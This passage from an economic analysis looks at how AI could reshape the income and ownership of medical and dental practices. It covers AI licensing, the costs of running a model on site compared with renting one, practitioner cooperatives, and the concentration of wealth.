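Under such a law, the company would take over the practitioner's legal position, and its share of the gain would depend on how many other companies had a licence. If approval were quick and cheap, dozens of companies might offer the same acne treatment, and competition would push the price towards the cost of providing it. Slow or expensive approval would leave a few licensed companies with the economic rent that scarcity once brought doctors. Companies would also need insurers to accept them, and many states would have to change their rules on the corporate practice of medicine.

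The AMA wants states to authorise AI systems for defined clinical functions. Under its October 2026 framework, such an authorisation is not a licence to practise medicine. That would leave doctors in charge of the rest of the patient's care, though companies could still employ them as supervisors.

### How AI compares with doctors

Doctronic's proposal to Utah cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its software and the clinicians agreed on the main diagnosis in 81% of cases and on treatment in 99.2%. When the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers preferred the software's 36.1% of the time. Doctronic's own team ran the study, and agreement does not show that the software or the clinicians were right.

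Google researchers made a more direct comparison in 2025 with AMIE, an AI system that interviews patients by text. Actors played patients in 159 cases, and AMIE and 20 family doctors interviewed them through the same chat window. Specialists rated AMIE higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 measures, including diagnostic accuracy. The doctors were at a disadvantage because they seldom work by text chat, but Doctronic's patients use this kind of interface. AI models have improved considerably since then.

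AI can also make clinicians better at their work. In a study of nearly 40,000 visits at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, clinicians with an AI assistant checking their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without. Results like this favour owners who use AI and anyone who employs less experienced clinicians.

### Experts who train their competitors

Professionals may be helping to make themselves easier to replace. Ganuthula and Balaraman (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Professional Input* that experts transfer their judgement to AI when they label examples, as doctors do when they mark disease on scans, and when they correct the software's drafts. They also do so when they explain decisions they used to make by intuition, for example by recording why they overrode a recommendation. Each makes the tool more useful to the expert and to anyone who might use it instead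 of the expert.

In Utah's pilots, doctors review the software's decisions, and the state uses their rate of agreement with the software to decide when to require fewer reviews. Doctronic analyses every disagreement, and its proposal describes feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training. The doctors are paid for their time but, as far as the agreement shows, receive no share in the software.

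An individual doctor would gain little by refusing to help train AI. Suppose a company offers a dermatologist $150 an hour to correct its acne program. The dermatologist gets all the pay, while any fall in fees is spread across thousands of dermatologists. If one declines, another will accept. Doctors could bargain together for a stake in the product, but a company can also train its models on textbooks, published research and records from hospitals that own their data.

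Ganuthula and Balaraman expect some expertise to remain hard to transfer, particularly physical skills such as a surgeon's touch. They make an argument about how knowledge spreads and do not measure what happened to professionals' incomes. Their conclusion also applies less to professionals who own their practices, because a dentist whose diagnostic skill became common would still have the patients, the premises and the right to bill.

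### Liability, trust and lobbying

Licences may stay scarce because somebody has to answer for mistakes, but companies can also take on that liability. Utah requires companies to carry malpractice cover for their AI or to insure themselves, and it forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. Drug Topics (2026) quotes an expert who says that Doctronic has accepted liability for itself and its doctors. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not worked out who is responsible for AI's errors, mostly because nobody has asked them to. This uncertainty may deter companies for some years. But if insurers can price the risk, liability becomes another cost for the company, and it may be lower than the cost of a doctor's time.

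Patients' preferences protect some practitioners more than others. A person with a frightening diagnosis may want a doctor they know, while someone who needs three more months of blood pressure pills may prefer the faster option. Doctronic said in 2025 that it had handled more than 14 million chats, which suggests many people will talk to an AI about their health when it is free. It is less clear whether they will accept it in place of a doctor they could easily see.

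Doctors are also resisting politically. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. The board has since set up a working group that comments on new proposals.

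The AMA, which has far more influence in other states, has adopted a policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence (*Who can be licensed as a physician?*). Legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July, according to Tanner. The doctors' lobby spent decades opposing wider powers for nurse practitioners, which delayed those powers but did not prevent them. A similar delay over AI could be worth a great deal to a doctor ten years from retirement and much less to a medical student.

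### Hands-on work and dental robots

Dentists have more time than most doctors before AI can do their work, because software alone cannot fill a tooth. Robots are beginning to do some of the physical work. Yomi, which the FDA first cleared in 2016, guides the dentist's drill during implant surgery and resists movement away from the planned position. The dentist still holds the drill, so the robot extends the dentist's skill. But in Xi'an, China, in 2017, a robot placed two implants in a patient while dentists stood by without touching the instruments.

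In 2024 the American company Perceptive reported that its robot had prepared a patient's tooth for a crown without a dentist holding the drill. The company said this took about 15 minutes, compared with two hours for the usual procedure. One successful procedure does not show how the robot handles a patient who moves or a tooth that breaks, and someone still has to numb the mouth, place the device and deal with complications.

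If the company's figures held up in ordinary practice, a dentist could prepare eight crowns in the time one takes now, many more than most practices' patients need. Early buyers could fill the spare time by attracting other dentists' patients, probably with lower prices. A maker without close rivals could also charge dentists for each tooth, as Visx once charged for each eye.

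## Whether practitioners can own AI instead of renting it

Professionals whose licences protect less of their income could make up for it by owning the AI that does the work. This is already possible for simple jobs. A doctor can buy a desktop computer, download a free model and have it draft visit notes without a subscription. For most small practices, though, a subscription is cheaper, and the best free models are too big for such a machine. Ownership has worked better for large groups, including a cooperative of German tax advisers that has supplied its members' software for decades.

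### What a practice could own

Owning AI can mean owning a machine, a program or a stake in a company. Every kind leaves the owner dependent on somebody.

| What the practitioner owns | What it brings in | Whom the owner still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The computer | Lower fees for computing, and a resale value | Chip makers, and whoever supplies the models |
| A copy of an open-weight model | Lower fees, and terms that nobody can change | Developers, for newer versions |
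| A model adapted to the practice's records | Drafts that need less correcting | Developers, and someone to repeat the work for each new model |
| Software that AI has written for the practice | A saved subscription | The record vendor, for access to patient data |
| A share in a cooperative's system | Refunds, and a vote | The cooperative's managers and suppliers |
| Shares in AI companies | Dividends and a higher share price | The companies' managers |

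A practice can own a copy of an open-weight model without owning a computer that can run it, because many hosting companies will run the same model for a fee. If one host raises its price, the practice can move to another and keep the model it is used to.

A practice can adapt a model in two main ways. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples, such as draft notes paired with the versions the doctor signed. The cheaper way leaves the model unchanged and gives it a few relevant past notes with each request. Either way, the practice keeps the know-how that passes to headquarters in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's economic model. But a few thousand notes can teach a model a doctor's abbreviations and preferences, and very little medicine. A fine-tuned model can also reproduce parts of the notes it learned from, so the practice has to guard the model file as carefully as the records themselves.

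AI can also write ordinary software for a practice. Suppose a practice pays $300 a month for a program that sends reminders and forms to patients. The owner could build a replacement with an AI coding tool for $200 in fees and ten hours of work, valued at $150 an hour. If the program works, the practice recovers the $1,700 in under six months, but two hours of repairs a month would use up the saving. Vendors' rivals can copy simple software just as cheaply, so vendors will probably have to cut their prices, and practices may get much of the benefit without writing their own software.

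Shares in AI companies are a kind of insurance against income lost to AI. If AI lowered a dentist's income by $50,000 a year and $100,000 of shares tripled in value, the $200,000 profit would cover four years of the loss. The dentist would still have no say over what the companies charge. The shares could also do badly even if AI did well, because their price already includes the profits investors expect.

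### What it costs to run a model in the office

A practice that buys a computer to run its own model pays for it roughly as follows:

**monthly cost of owning = (hardware price ÷ months of use) + power + upkeep**

Owning AI is cheaper if its total cost is less than the subscription or usage fees it replaces. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) makes the same kind of comparison for organisations in general, and cites privacy, long-run cost and the difficulty of changing suppliers as reasons for interest in local models.

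The machine in this example is NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a box 15 centimetres square with 128 gigabytes of memory. It went on sale in October 2025 for $3,999. In February 2026 NVIDIA raised the price to $4,699, citing a worldwide memory shortage (NVIDIA, *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement*, 2026). By October the machine cost $6,995, and a version with half the memory cost $4,999 (Funk, *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*, 2026).

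Other makers raised their prices too. Digital Matters' *Local AI Hardware Prices Nearly Doubled in 2026* (2026) reports that a comparable desktop from the computer maker Framework costs 73% more than at its launch in early 2025 and is out of stock. AI data centres use the same memory, so a clinic that wants to stop renting AI has to compete for chips with the companies it rents from. Practices that bought early paid far less than their machines would cost to replace now.

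If the machine lasts three years, it costs $194 a month at October's price. Running it at the full 240 watts of its power supply for ten hours a day, 21 days a month, uses about 50 kilowatt-hours, or $10 at an assumed 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. An hour of a technician's time each month adds $100. The total is $304 a month, compared with $221 at the launch price. The subscription price in the table, $59 a month, comes from Commure's *Medical Transcription in 2026*.

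| Clinicians | Owning, at the October 2026 price | Owning, at the 2025 launch price | Subscriptions at $59 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $304 | $221 | $59 |
| 3 | $304 | $221 | $177 |
| 4 | $304 | $221 | $236 |
| 6 | $304 | $221 | $354 |
| 10 | $304 | $221 | $590 |

Higher memory prices raised the break-even point from four clinicians to six. A cheaper machine would lower it again. AMD, a rival chip maker, launched one with the same amount of memory in June 2026 for $3,999.

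The other assumptions matter as much as the price. If the machine is out of date after 18 months, the practice needs nine clinicians to break even. It needs 11 if a technician has to spend four hours a month on the machine, but only four if the owner is happy to maintain it unpaid. Extra uses also help, because they cost the owner almost nothing. If the same machine drafts letters and insurance appeals that would otherwise require a second $59 subscription for each clinician, three clinicians are enough.

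### Paying for each use

A practice that can run its own software can rent AI more cheaply by paying a model's developer for each use. Anthropic charges $2 per million tokens that its Claude Sonnet 5 model reads and $10 per million that it writes. A token is a piece of text averaging about three quarters of a word.

Suppose a visit produces a transcript of 4,000 tokens, the instructions add 1,000, and the model writes a note of 1,000. Reading and writing cost one cent each, or two cents per note, so a doctor with 20 visits a day would spend about $8 a month. Free software such as OpenAI's Whisper can turn the speech into text on a good office computer.

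The practice needs a technician whether it owns the model or pays by use, so usage fees should be compared only with the $204 a month for hardware and power. Owning becomes cheaper at about 10,200 notes a month, which is the work of 24 doctors and would require the machine to draft one note a minute all day. On these assumptions, a small practice has little reason to own a machine to save on running costs.

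By the same calculation, a scribe company paying Anthropic's list price would spend only $8 of a $59 subscription on the model, and the rest would cover the company's software, support, marketing and profit. Tholen's argument that owners of the underlying models collect much of the income therefore does not yet fit this market well.

### How far behind the free models are

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months for hacking and about seven for working out how to assemble furniture from photographs. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be the better guide, because developers cannot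 train their models on questions they have not seen.

A clinic with a DGX Spark would be further behind than any of these figures. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published. But Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and NVIDIA's *DGX Spark Available October 15* gives the machine's limit as 200 billion. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model would need the memory of 11 such machines.

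NVIDIA's larger desk-side computer was listed for almost $100,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia’s GB300-powered DGX Station desktop tower listed for nearly $100,000 online*. Spread over three years, that is about $2,800 a month, the price of 47 scribe subscriptions. A small practice that wants the best open-weight model will have to rent it from a host.

The delay hardly matters for visit notes. A model that wrote acceptable notes last year will still write them next year, and its owner can replace it with a better one of the same size for free. The delay may matter more for diagnosis, because a patient harmed by a missed cancer could ask why the doctor relied on a weaker model than the clinic next door used.

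### What else a practice gains or loses by owning

An AI scribe that runs on a computer in the office doesn't send recordings anywhere. No vendor can raise its price, withdraw it or change it without notice. One vendor updated the scribe that Wisconsin researchers were using without telling them. Privacy is a stronger reason for a psychiatrist to run a scribe in the office than for a dentist, but the benefit is easy to exaggerate. Most practices keep their records on a vendor's servers, so the finished note is sent off-site anyway.

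The practice then has to do the vendor's work. It must install security updates, make backups, encrypt the recordings and protect the machine from theft. A scribe company that handles patient data for an American practice has to accept legal duties to protect that data, but a practice with its own system bears the whole cost of a breach. The doctor is responsible for mistakes in the notes either way, though a vendor's contract may offer some help with claims.

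Connecting to the patient record is the hardest part. Small clinics use dozens of record systems, and each connection takes time and money to build. According to the interview published by Sacra, even venture-backed scribe companies have trouble building enough of these connections. A doctor with a homemade scribe will usually have to copy and paste each note into the record.

A practice with fewer than six clinicians therefore does better to rent a scribe, if it can get a flat price, leave at a month's notice and take its notes with it. Open-weight models still help that practice, because they limit what a vendor can charge. Owning a machine would cost a three-doctor practice $101 per doctor a month, so a scribe vendor that charged much more than that would risk losing the practice, even if no cheaper vendor remained. Open-weight models don't protect the practice from the vendor of its record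 system, because the main cost of leaving that system is moving the records.

An open-weight alternative would be worth far more if AI took over more of the work. Software that halved the office payroll of an average small dental practice would save it $54,000 a year, and a supplier with no rivals could charge nearly all of that. If an open-weight model did the job almost as well, the practice could keep most of the savings, whether it ran the model itself or paid a host.

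### Competition among model suppliers

Competition seems to be holding down the price of rented models. Digital Matters reports that Anthropic cancelled a plan to raise the price of Claude Sonnet 5 by half, to $3 and $15 per million tokens, on 1 September 2026. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Why 35 health systems teamed up on AI*, Ashish Atreja, who leads a group of health systems working on AI, says scribe prices have fallen fourfold since the first products.

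Tunguz (2026), an investor, calculated in July that the median leading open-weight model cost only about 15% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The small difference could mean that free rivals have already forced down the prices of closed models. It could also mean that running a large model is expensive for everyone, so customers would gain little by switching.

Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated at the end of 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 88% of what companies spent on access to language models. Open-weight models had about 11%, down from a year earlier, even though anyone could switch to them. Businesses apparently thought the best models were worth the extra money, or found it easier to stay with a large supplier.

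OpenAI probably charged well above its running costs. The Information, a technology news site, reported that in October 2025 OpenAI kept about 70% of its revenue from paying users after the cost of running the models for them, up from 52% at the end of 2024. That money has to pay for research and for training the next model, and OpenAI was still losing money overall. As with Intuitive, it is hard to say how much of the margin is economic rent. Customers are safer from price-fixing than surgeons were with the eye-laser pool, because the three big suppliers would have to persuade the developers of open-weight models to join any agreement on prices.

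### Charging by result

Some suppliers charge for what the AI achieves. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, charges 99 cents for each question its AI agent resolves and nothing for the rest. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote in January 2026 that as AI moved into work such as drug discovery, the company expected new kinds of contract that would give it a share of the value created.

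A doctor's practice could be offered the same kind of contract for billing. Suppose an AI program appeals against claims that insurers have refused, recovers $40,000 a year and charges 10%. The practice pays $4,000 and keeps $36,000. It pays nothing if the appeals fail, which is attractive for an untried product. If the developer later buys a better model and the program recovers $80,000, the fee doubles, though the appeals may cost no more to write.

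Competition among vendors would lower the percentage of a practice's income that AI suppliers take. Some states also restrict the sharing of professional fees, which may prevent suppliers from taking a percentage at all. New York's settlement with Aspen Dental was based on such a rule.

Record vendors can already demand a share of what other software companies earn. Brendan Keeler, a specialist in connecting health software, says in an interview with Sacra that the scribe maker Abridge gave Epic a large stake and a share of its revenue in return for access to Epic's hospitals. Part of the price a hospital pays for the scribe therefore goes to Epic, though the hospital sees only one price.

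### Building AI together

Doctors in Alberta have shown that a health system can run its own AI scribe. Four emergency doctors, two engineers and a few colleagues developed the software, which Vaid, Weldon and colleagues (2026) describe in *Berta*. Between November 2024 and July 2025, 198 emergency doctors used it in 105 hospitals and clinics for about 22,000 patient visits. It cost less than $30 per doctor a month to run, compared with $99 to $600 for commercial scribes. The province's health service has approved it for 850 doctors, and the code is free for anyone to use.

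The saving is smaller than those prices suggest. Commercial scribes now start at $59 or less, and the $30 covers computing but not the team's salaries. If the two engineers cost $300,000 a year between them, their pay would add $126 a month per doctor with 198 doctors, or $29 with 850. The doctors also used the scribe lightly, averaging about 28 visits each in the busiest month, while an office doctor who used one for every patient might record 420.

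The Alberta system also rented part of its AI. It turned speech into text with free software but wrote its notes with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the health service used through the data company Snowflake. The system lets its operator replace GPT-4o with a model that runs locally, so the health service could leave OpenAI without rebuilding the rest. Doctors still have to paste the notes into the patient's record.

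A group of American orthopaedic surgeons has tried to own the company instead. They founded TurnKey AI Practice and raised more than $1 million from other doctors, who also test the product in their own practices, according to KevinMD. The founders write on KevinMD (2026) that medicine has been taking away doctors' autonomy and that they want to restore it. They have not published results. A million dollars is very little beside the nearly $1.6 billion that investors put into scribe companies in nine months of 2025, though a company that builds on other people's models needs far less than one that trains its own.

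Hospitals are also working together. VALID AI, the group of 35 health systems that Atreja leads, hopes to build generative AI services that its members can share. If it succeeds, the health systems that organise care will own the services, and their doctors will benefit only as employees do.

The largest success comes from another profession. German tax advisers own DATEV, a software cooperative founded in 1966 that sells them accounting, tax and payroll programs. Its annual report, *Geschäftsbericht 2025* (2026), reports 40,296 members and revenue of €1.65 billion. DATEV refunded €63.6 million of that to members in proportion to their purchases, an average of almost €1,600 each. Its operating profit before the refund was 8% of revenue, compared with 29% at Intuitive, although the two businesses have little in common.

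The cooperative can also afford to develop AI. It spent €311 million on research and development in 2025, about €7,700 per member, and it has its own data centre. Its programs suggest how to book invoices and bank payments, and a chatbot answers tax questions from the cooperative's reference library and cites its sources. Members test prototypes before release. The refund does not prove that DATEV's prices are lower than a commercial vendor's would be. The cooperative paid more for rented software and licences in 2025 than in 2024, so its members still depend on other companies.

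If 100,000 dentists, about half of those in the United States, each paid $50 a month, they would raise $60 million a year. That is less than a fifth of DATEV's research budget, but it would cover much of the cost if the dentists started from open-weight models and built only a scribe and a program for reading X-rays. They would have to agree on a product first, and each dentist would be tempted to wait and join after the others had paid to develop it.

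American doctors have set up their own supplier before, when commercial terms became bad enough. In 1976, after insurers sharply raised the price of malpractice cover, a group of doctors in California founded The Doctors Company, an insurer that still belongs to the doctors it insures. Users of AI scribes have no such grievance while they can get a scribe for $59 a month or less.

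## What this means for the concentration of economic power

Practitioners who own their practices, or a share in a software cooperative, keep some of the income from automation. When companies own the practices and software instead, more of that income goes to shareholders, and in the United States the richest tenth of households own most shares. Practice owners are well off too, so this shift mostly moves money from the rich to the very rich. People on ordinary incomes gain mainly when treatment gets cheaper.

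### Who receives a practice's profit

Owner-run businesses provide much of the income of the highest-earning Americans. Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2019), in *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century*, linked the tax records of 11 million businesses to their owners. They studied pass-through businesses, whose owners pay income tax on the profit instead of the business paying corporate tax. These businesses supply 30% to 40% of the income of the top 1%. In 2014 they paid the top 0.1% about $264 billion, while the 10,700 best-known executives of large listed companies earned $33 billion in total.

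A typical business owner in the top 1%, but below the top 0.1%, owns a single-location business in professional or health services, such as a dental practice. Among people earning more than $1 million, doctors' offices were the fourth most profitable kind of pass-through business in 2014, making $8.0 billion compared with $28.6 billion for law firms.

Smith and colleagues estimated how much profit depends on the owner's own work by studying businesses whose owners had earned over $1 million and died before old age. Profit fell by 82% compared with similar businesses after an owner died, and by 83% after an owner retired. They conclude that about three-quarters of the profit at the top is a return on the owner's skill, effort, reputation and connections, and a quarter on the business's other assets.

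Most of these businesses were not medical or dental practices, and an owner's sudden death does more damage than a planned sale, in which the old owner can introduce patients to the new one. But if a practice with $400,000 in profit followed the same pattern, $300,000 would depend on its owner and only $100,000 on things a buyer could take over. AI that copied the owner's skill would threaten the $300,000.

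Tax returns don't show this division clearly, because owners can report their pay as profit. Equitable Growth's *Preferential pass-through tax rates and the declining share of labor income* reports that when companies switched to pass-through status, wages fell by about 2% of sales at the average company. At doctors' and dentists' offices, wages fell by 6.4% of sales and reported profit rose by 7.8% of sales.

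A small group of households owns most shares, according to Federal Reserve figures for late 2025 cited in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026). If $100 of profit moved from an independent practice to a listed company whose shares were owned in the same proportions, about $50 would go to the richest 1% of households, $37 to the next 9%, $12 to the next 40% and $1 to the poorer half.

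### Owners who become employees or renters

Doctors were giving up ownership of their practices long before AI. The share who owned one fell from 72.1% in 1988 to 57.7% in 1994, according to the AMA's *Employed physicians now exceed those who own their practices*. By 2024 it was about 35%.

Becker's ASC Review's *Only 1 in 5 physicians is independent* reports that hospitals employed 59.7% of doctors by January 2026. Other corporate employers, including insurers and private equity funds, had increased the number of doctors they employed from about 77,800 to 149,600 in eight years. This count may understate how many doctors are independent, because it may class some doctors' own professional companies as corporate employers. The AMA, which surveys doctors directly, found 42% in private practice in 2024.

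An owner who becomes an employee no longer receives future gains automatically and gets only the share the employer offers. In the earlier example, software raised a practice's profit by $40,000 a year and its sale price, at six times profit, by $240,000, and both gains go to whoever owns the practice.

A dentist who rents the tool can still own the practice but lose part of its value to the vendor. If the vendor raises its price by $20,000 a year and the practice has no alternative, the dentist's income falls by $20,000 and the practice loses $120,000 in value. The vendor's shareholders gain an asset worth about $120,000.

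Practice owners can drop an insurer or change suppliers, while employees who dislike their employer's choices can only argue or leave. Employees' one advantage in bargaining is that they can form a union, whereas American competition law generally stops independent practices from negotiating fees together.

Political influence may also shift from doctors to their employers. Doctors persuaded Medicare to soften its cut for same-day procedures, and virtual care companies won a two-year delay to the rule on remote monitoring. If more doctors work for hospitals and chains, those employers will probably do more of the lobbying. This would be only partly a loss to the public, since doctors' groups have also used their influence to keep out nurse practitioners.

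### When AI suppliers buy what their customers own

Suppliers can use their profits to buy their customers' businesses. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models this for a country that rents AI from a foreign company, with 2,000 households, a government and a business sector. Robots earn an ordinary return because anyone can build more of them. The AI owner also collects economic rent for its model, which Wossnig sets at a quarter of the value that AI and office workers produce together, or about 13% of the country's output.

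The AI owner spends the rent on shares in the country's businesses and eventually holds about 69% of their capital. Wossnig compares ways to slow this down.

| Policy | Foreign share of capital | Tax raised, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 0% |
| 15% tax on robots' income | 64% | 1.5% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 51% | 3.7% |
| 30% tax on licence fees leaving the country, paid out to residents | 40% | 4.0% |

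The robot tax does little because the lasting profit comes from the model. Ordinary corporate tax misses that profit too, because businesses deduct the licence fee as a cost.

The 69% figure depends on strong assumptions. Wossnig chose the size of the rent as an illustration, and in the basic version the foreign owner can spend the money only on the country's assets. An owner who takes the money home instead buys less of the economy, but the country invests less and becomes poorer.

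If a country owns the AI, as the United States does, ownership stays there but becomes less equal. Wossnig measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is 0.60 when the owners live in the country and 0.54 when they live abroad. The top tenth's share of wealth rises from 44% to 47%, but the top 1%'s share stays at 17% because Wossnig divides the rent in proportion to existing shareholdings. Shares in AI companies are probably more concentrated than shareholdings overall, so the model may understate the effect.

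Something similar could happen to independent practices. A vendor that makes $5,000 a year in profit from each of 1,000 dental practices could buy about five practices a year at $960,000 each. If state law barred it from owning them, it could buy their management companies instead.

### Who spends the gain

Bayraktar's concern is that shareholders spend little of what they gain. The richest tenth of households hold 87.4% of shares. People in the top fifth by income spend about 0.8 cents more when their wealth rises by a dollar, and everyone else spends about 7.5 cents. An extra dollar of share value from AI profits therefore raises spending by:

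**(0.874 × 0.8 cents) + (0.126 × 7.5 cents) = 1.6 cents**

The same calculation would give about 6.2 cents if every household owned an equal number of shares. This estimate is rough because Bayraktar applies the spending habits of the top fifth by income to the top tenth by wealth. It also concerns a rise in wealth, and people spend much more of an extra dollar of income than of an extra dollar of wealth.

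The calculation gives little reason to favour independent practitioners in particular. Most dentists who own practices are in the top fifth by income, so their spending is more like that of shareholders than that of their patients. Money raises spending more when it goes to patients or office staff.

Bayraktar also built a full model of the economy, in which households differ in skill and wealth. Raising the share of automation profits that goes to domestic households from zero to 60% increased their total consumption by only 1.5%. Consumption was 91% higher when the model assumed that AI makes it easier to move into skilled work than when it assumed that AI makes it harder. The model pays out the profits in proportion to existing wealth, so poor households receive almost nothing in either case, and the first result does not rule out larger gains from spreading ownership more widely.

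### When scarce skills become more valuable

If AI makes diagnosis nearly free, patients may have more money to spend on treatment that still needs a dentist's hands. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, works out when this happens in a model with three goods. Automation makes the first cheaper, the second is in fixed supply, and the third stands for everything else. The income of those who own the scarce good is:

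**scarcity income = k × (people's other income − spending on the automated good)**

Here k measures how much people value the scarce good compared with everything else. Scarcity income rises only if total spending on the automated good falls, and a lower price does not guarantee that.

In an invented town, people earn $10 million a year from other sources, k is 1 and dentists' time is the scarce good. If residents spend $4 million on automated diagnosis, the dentists earn $6 million. If diagnosis gets cheaper and spending on it falls to $2 million, they earn $8 million. But if the lower price leads people to use it so much more that spending rises to $5 million, the dentists' income falls to $5 million.

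Song assumes that competition keeps the price of the automated good close to its cost. A supplier with market power could keep spending on that good high by charging more, leaving less money for dentists. Robots or wider powers for hygienists could also increase the supply of dental work.

Song also shows that dividing one asset equally can make people less equal overall. Suppose Ann has 60% of a town's cash and 40% of its land, Ben has the rest, and the two assets count equally, so each person has half of the total. If the town divides the land equally, Ann has 55% of the total and Ben has 45%. Policymakers who want to spread ownership of practices therefore need to consider what else is owned by the people who would gain or lose from the change.

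### If machines could do all the work

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider a more extreme future. They start from Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth concentrates because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because building more capital lowered its return and raised wages. Extra hammers, for example, are less useful when there are not enough people to use them. Machines that work without people would remove this limit, and nearly all income would eventually go to whoever owned the machines.

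Trammell and Patel expect automation to make wealth more unequal than it is today. Much of the wealth of poorer Americans is in their homes, which would gain little value from automation. About 42% of Americans own no shares. The fastest-growing AI companies are often private and open only to large investors, and private companies' share of American corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a global tax on capital, with higher rates for the rich, could stop inequality from becoming extreme.

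An independent dental practice would be a poor asset if three-quarters of its profit depended on the owner's skill and machines could match that skill. The owner would be left with premises, used equipment and a list of patients who no longer needed a human dentist.

Economists have criticised the inference that if automation is easy, owners of capital will receive all income. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that capital's share of income could rise from about 30% to 70% and then stop. For it to reach 100%, either people must be worse than machines at every task, or capital must keep earning enough to attract new investment however much of it there is. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet, because machines become obsolete sooner. If investors want a 5% return, a $100,000 robot that loses 10% of its value in a year has to earn $15,000 that year,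 while one that loses 30% has to earn $35,000.

Albrecht also warns that taxing capital would hurt workers as long as they still have work to do, because investors would buy fewer machines, and workers with less equipment produce and earn less. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that economic debates about AI often rest on unstated assumptions. The unstated assumption here is how long the middle stage, in which workers still have work to do, will last. Albrecht's objection matters more than Trammell and Patel's argument for a dentist with 20 years of practice ahead, but less for the dentist's grandchildren.

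### The case against protecting independent owners

Part of a practitioner's income may be economic rent, paid by patients, because licensing laws limit who can compete with doctors and dentists. Smith and colleagues stress that the "human capital" in their estimates includes the ability to extract these rents. The average dentist who owns a practice earns nearly three times as much as a typical American household. If AI reduced that gap by making treatment cheaper, many people would consider it progress.

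The gain to each patient would be small, though. If competition took $50,000 a year from each of the roughly 146,000 American dentists who own practices, and all of it reached patients, they would gain $7.3 billion a year, or about $55 per household. Dentists would have far more reason to fight the change than patients would have to demand it.

Large organisers can also lower prices. A chain can spread the cost of one billing system over hundreds of offices and buy supplies in bulk, and competition may force it to pass on some of the savings. Corporate chains of laser eye clinics cut prices around 2000. But prices have more often risen after chains and private equity funds bought practices, as they did in Finland and in eight of ten American specialties. Laser eye surgery may differ because its patients saw and paid the full price, which insured patients often do not.

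Ownership by a large company does not in itself mean high inequality either. Trammell and Patel note that two companies grow 60% to 80% of America's carrots, but this hardly affects the distribution of income because carrots account for so little of total income. The same applies to dental crowns. The effect would be much larger if lawyers, accountants, doctors and dentists all came to rent their tools from the same few suppliers.

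### Whether cheap AI brings back small practices

AI could help small practices survive by doing work that only large organisations could afford to do well. A dentist who opens a practice must cover its fixed costs and earn at least what a job would pay. If supplies and laboratory work take 12% of fees, the smallest practice worth opening collects:

**minimum fees = (fixed costs + pay given up) ÷ 0.88**

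The small dental practices described at the start spent about $479,000 a year on staff, premises and administration, and an employed dentist earns about $177,000. The minimum is about $745,000 a year. If software costing $14,000 halved the $108,000 that these practices spend on office staff, the minimum would fall by only 6%, to about $700,000, because an assistant, a treatment room and the dentist's own time would still cost the same. The effect would be bigger for a practice that needs little more than a desk and a telephone.

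AI also addresses only some of the reasons owners sell. Of the doctors who had sold their practices in the previous ten years, 63.6% said they needed help with insurers' rules and paperwork, according to the Minnesota Medical Association's *More Physicians Working at Practices Owned by Hospitals or Private Equity Groups*. Software can do much of that. But in the AMA's 2022 survey, 80% of those who sold to a hospital named better rates from insurers as a main reason (Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians in private practice drops to 46.7%*). Even excellent software doesn't give a solo doctor much leverage over rates, because an insurer can do without one doctor.

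The national figures show no revival of independent practice so far. Only 47% of doctors worked in practices of ten or fewer in 2024, the first time the share had fallen below half, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Doctors continue to shift away from private practice*. Hospitals added 44,000 doctors in 2024 and 2025, according to the Indiana State Medical Association's *Fewer than one-fifth of US physicians are employed by a physician-owned practice*. These figures count where doctors work, not how many open a practice, so they could hide a small rise in new solo practices. They also mostly predate the free and bundled scribes of 2026.

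### What each remedy would change

The remedies differ in whose share they reduce and who gets the money. The table applies them to the crown tool from the first section, which brings a practice $200 per crown. The size of each change is invented.

| Remedy | Supplier | Manager | Patients and insurers | Dentist | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60 | $30 | $40 | $70 | – |
| Competition in repairs and supplies cuts the supplier's charge by $20 | $40 | $36 | $40 | $84 | – |
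| Easier data transfer cuts the charge by $10 | $50 | $33 | $40 | $77 | – |
| The law bans management fees that rise with profit | $60 | $0 | $40 | $100 | – |
| A cooperative supplies the tool and refunds 5% | $57 | $31 | $40 | $72 | – |
| A public fund owns a tenth of the supplier | $58 | $30 | $40 | $70 | $2 |
| The state takes 10% of the supplier's revenue | $54 | $30 | $40 | $70 | $6 |

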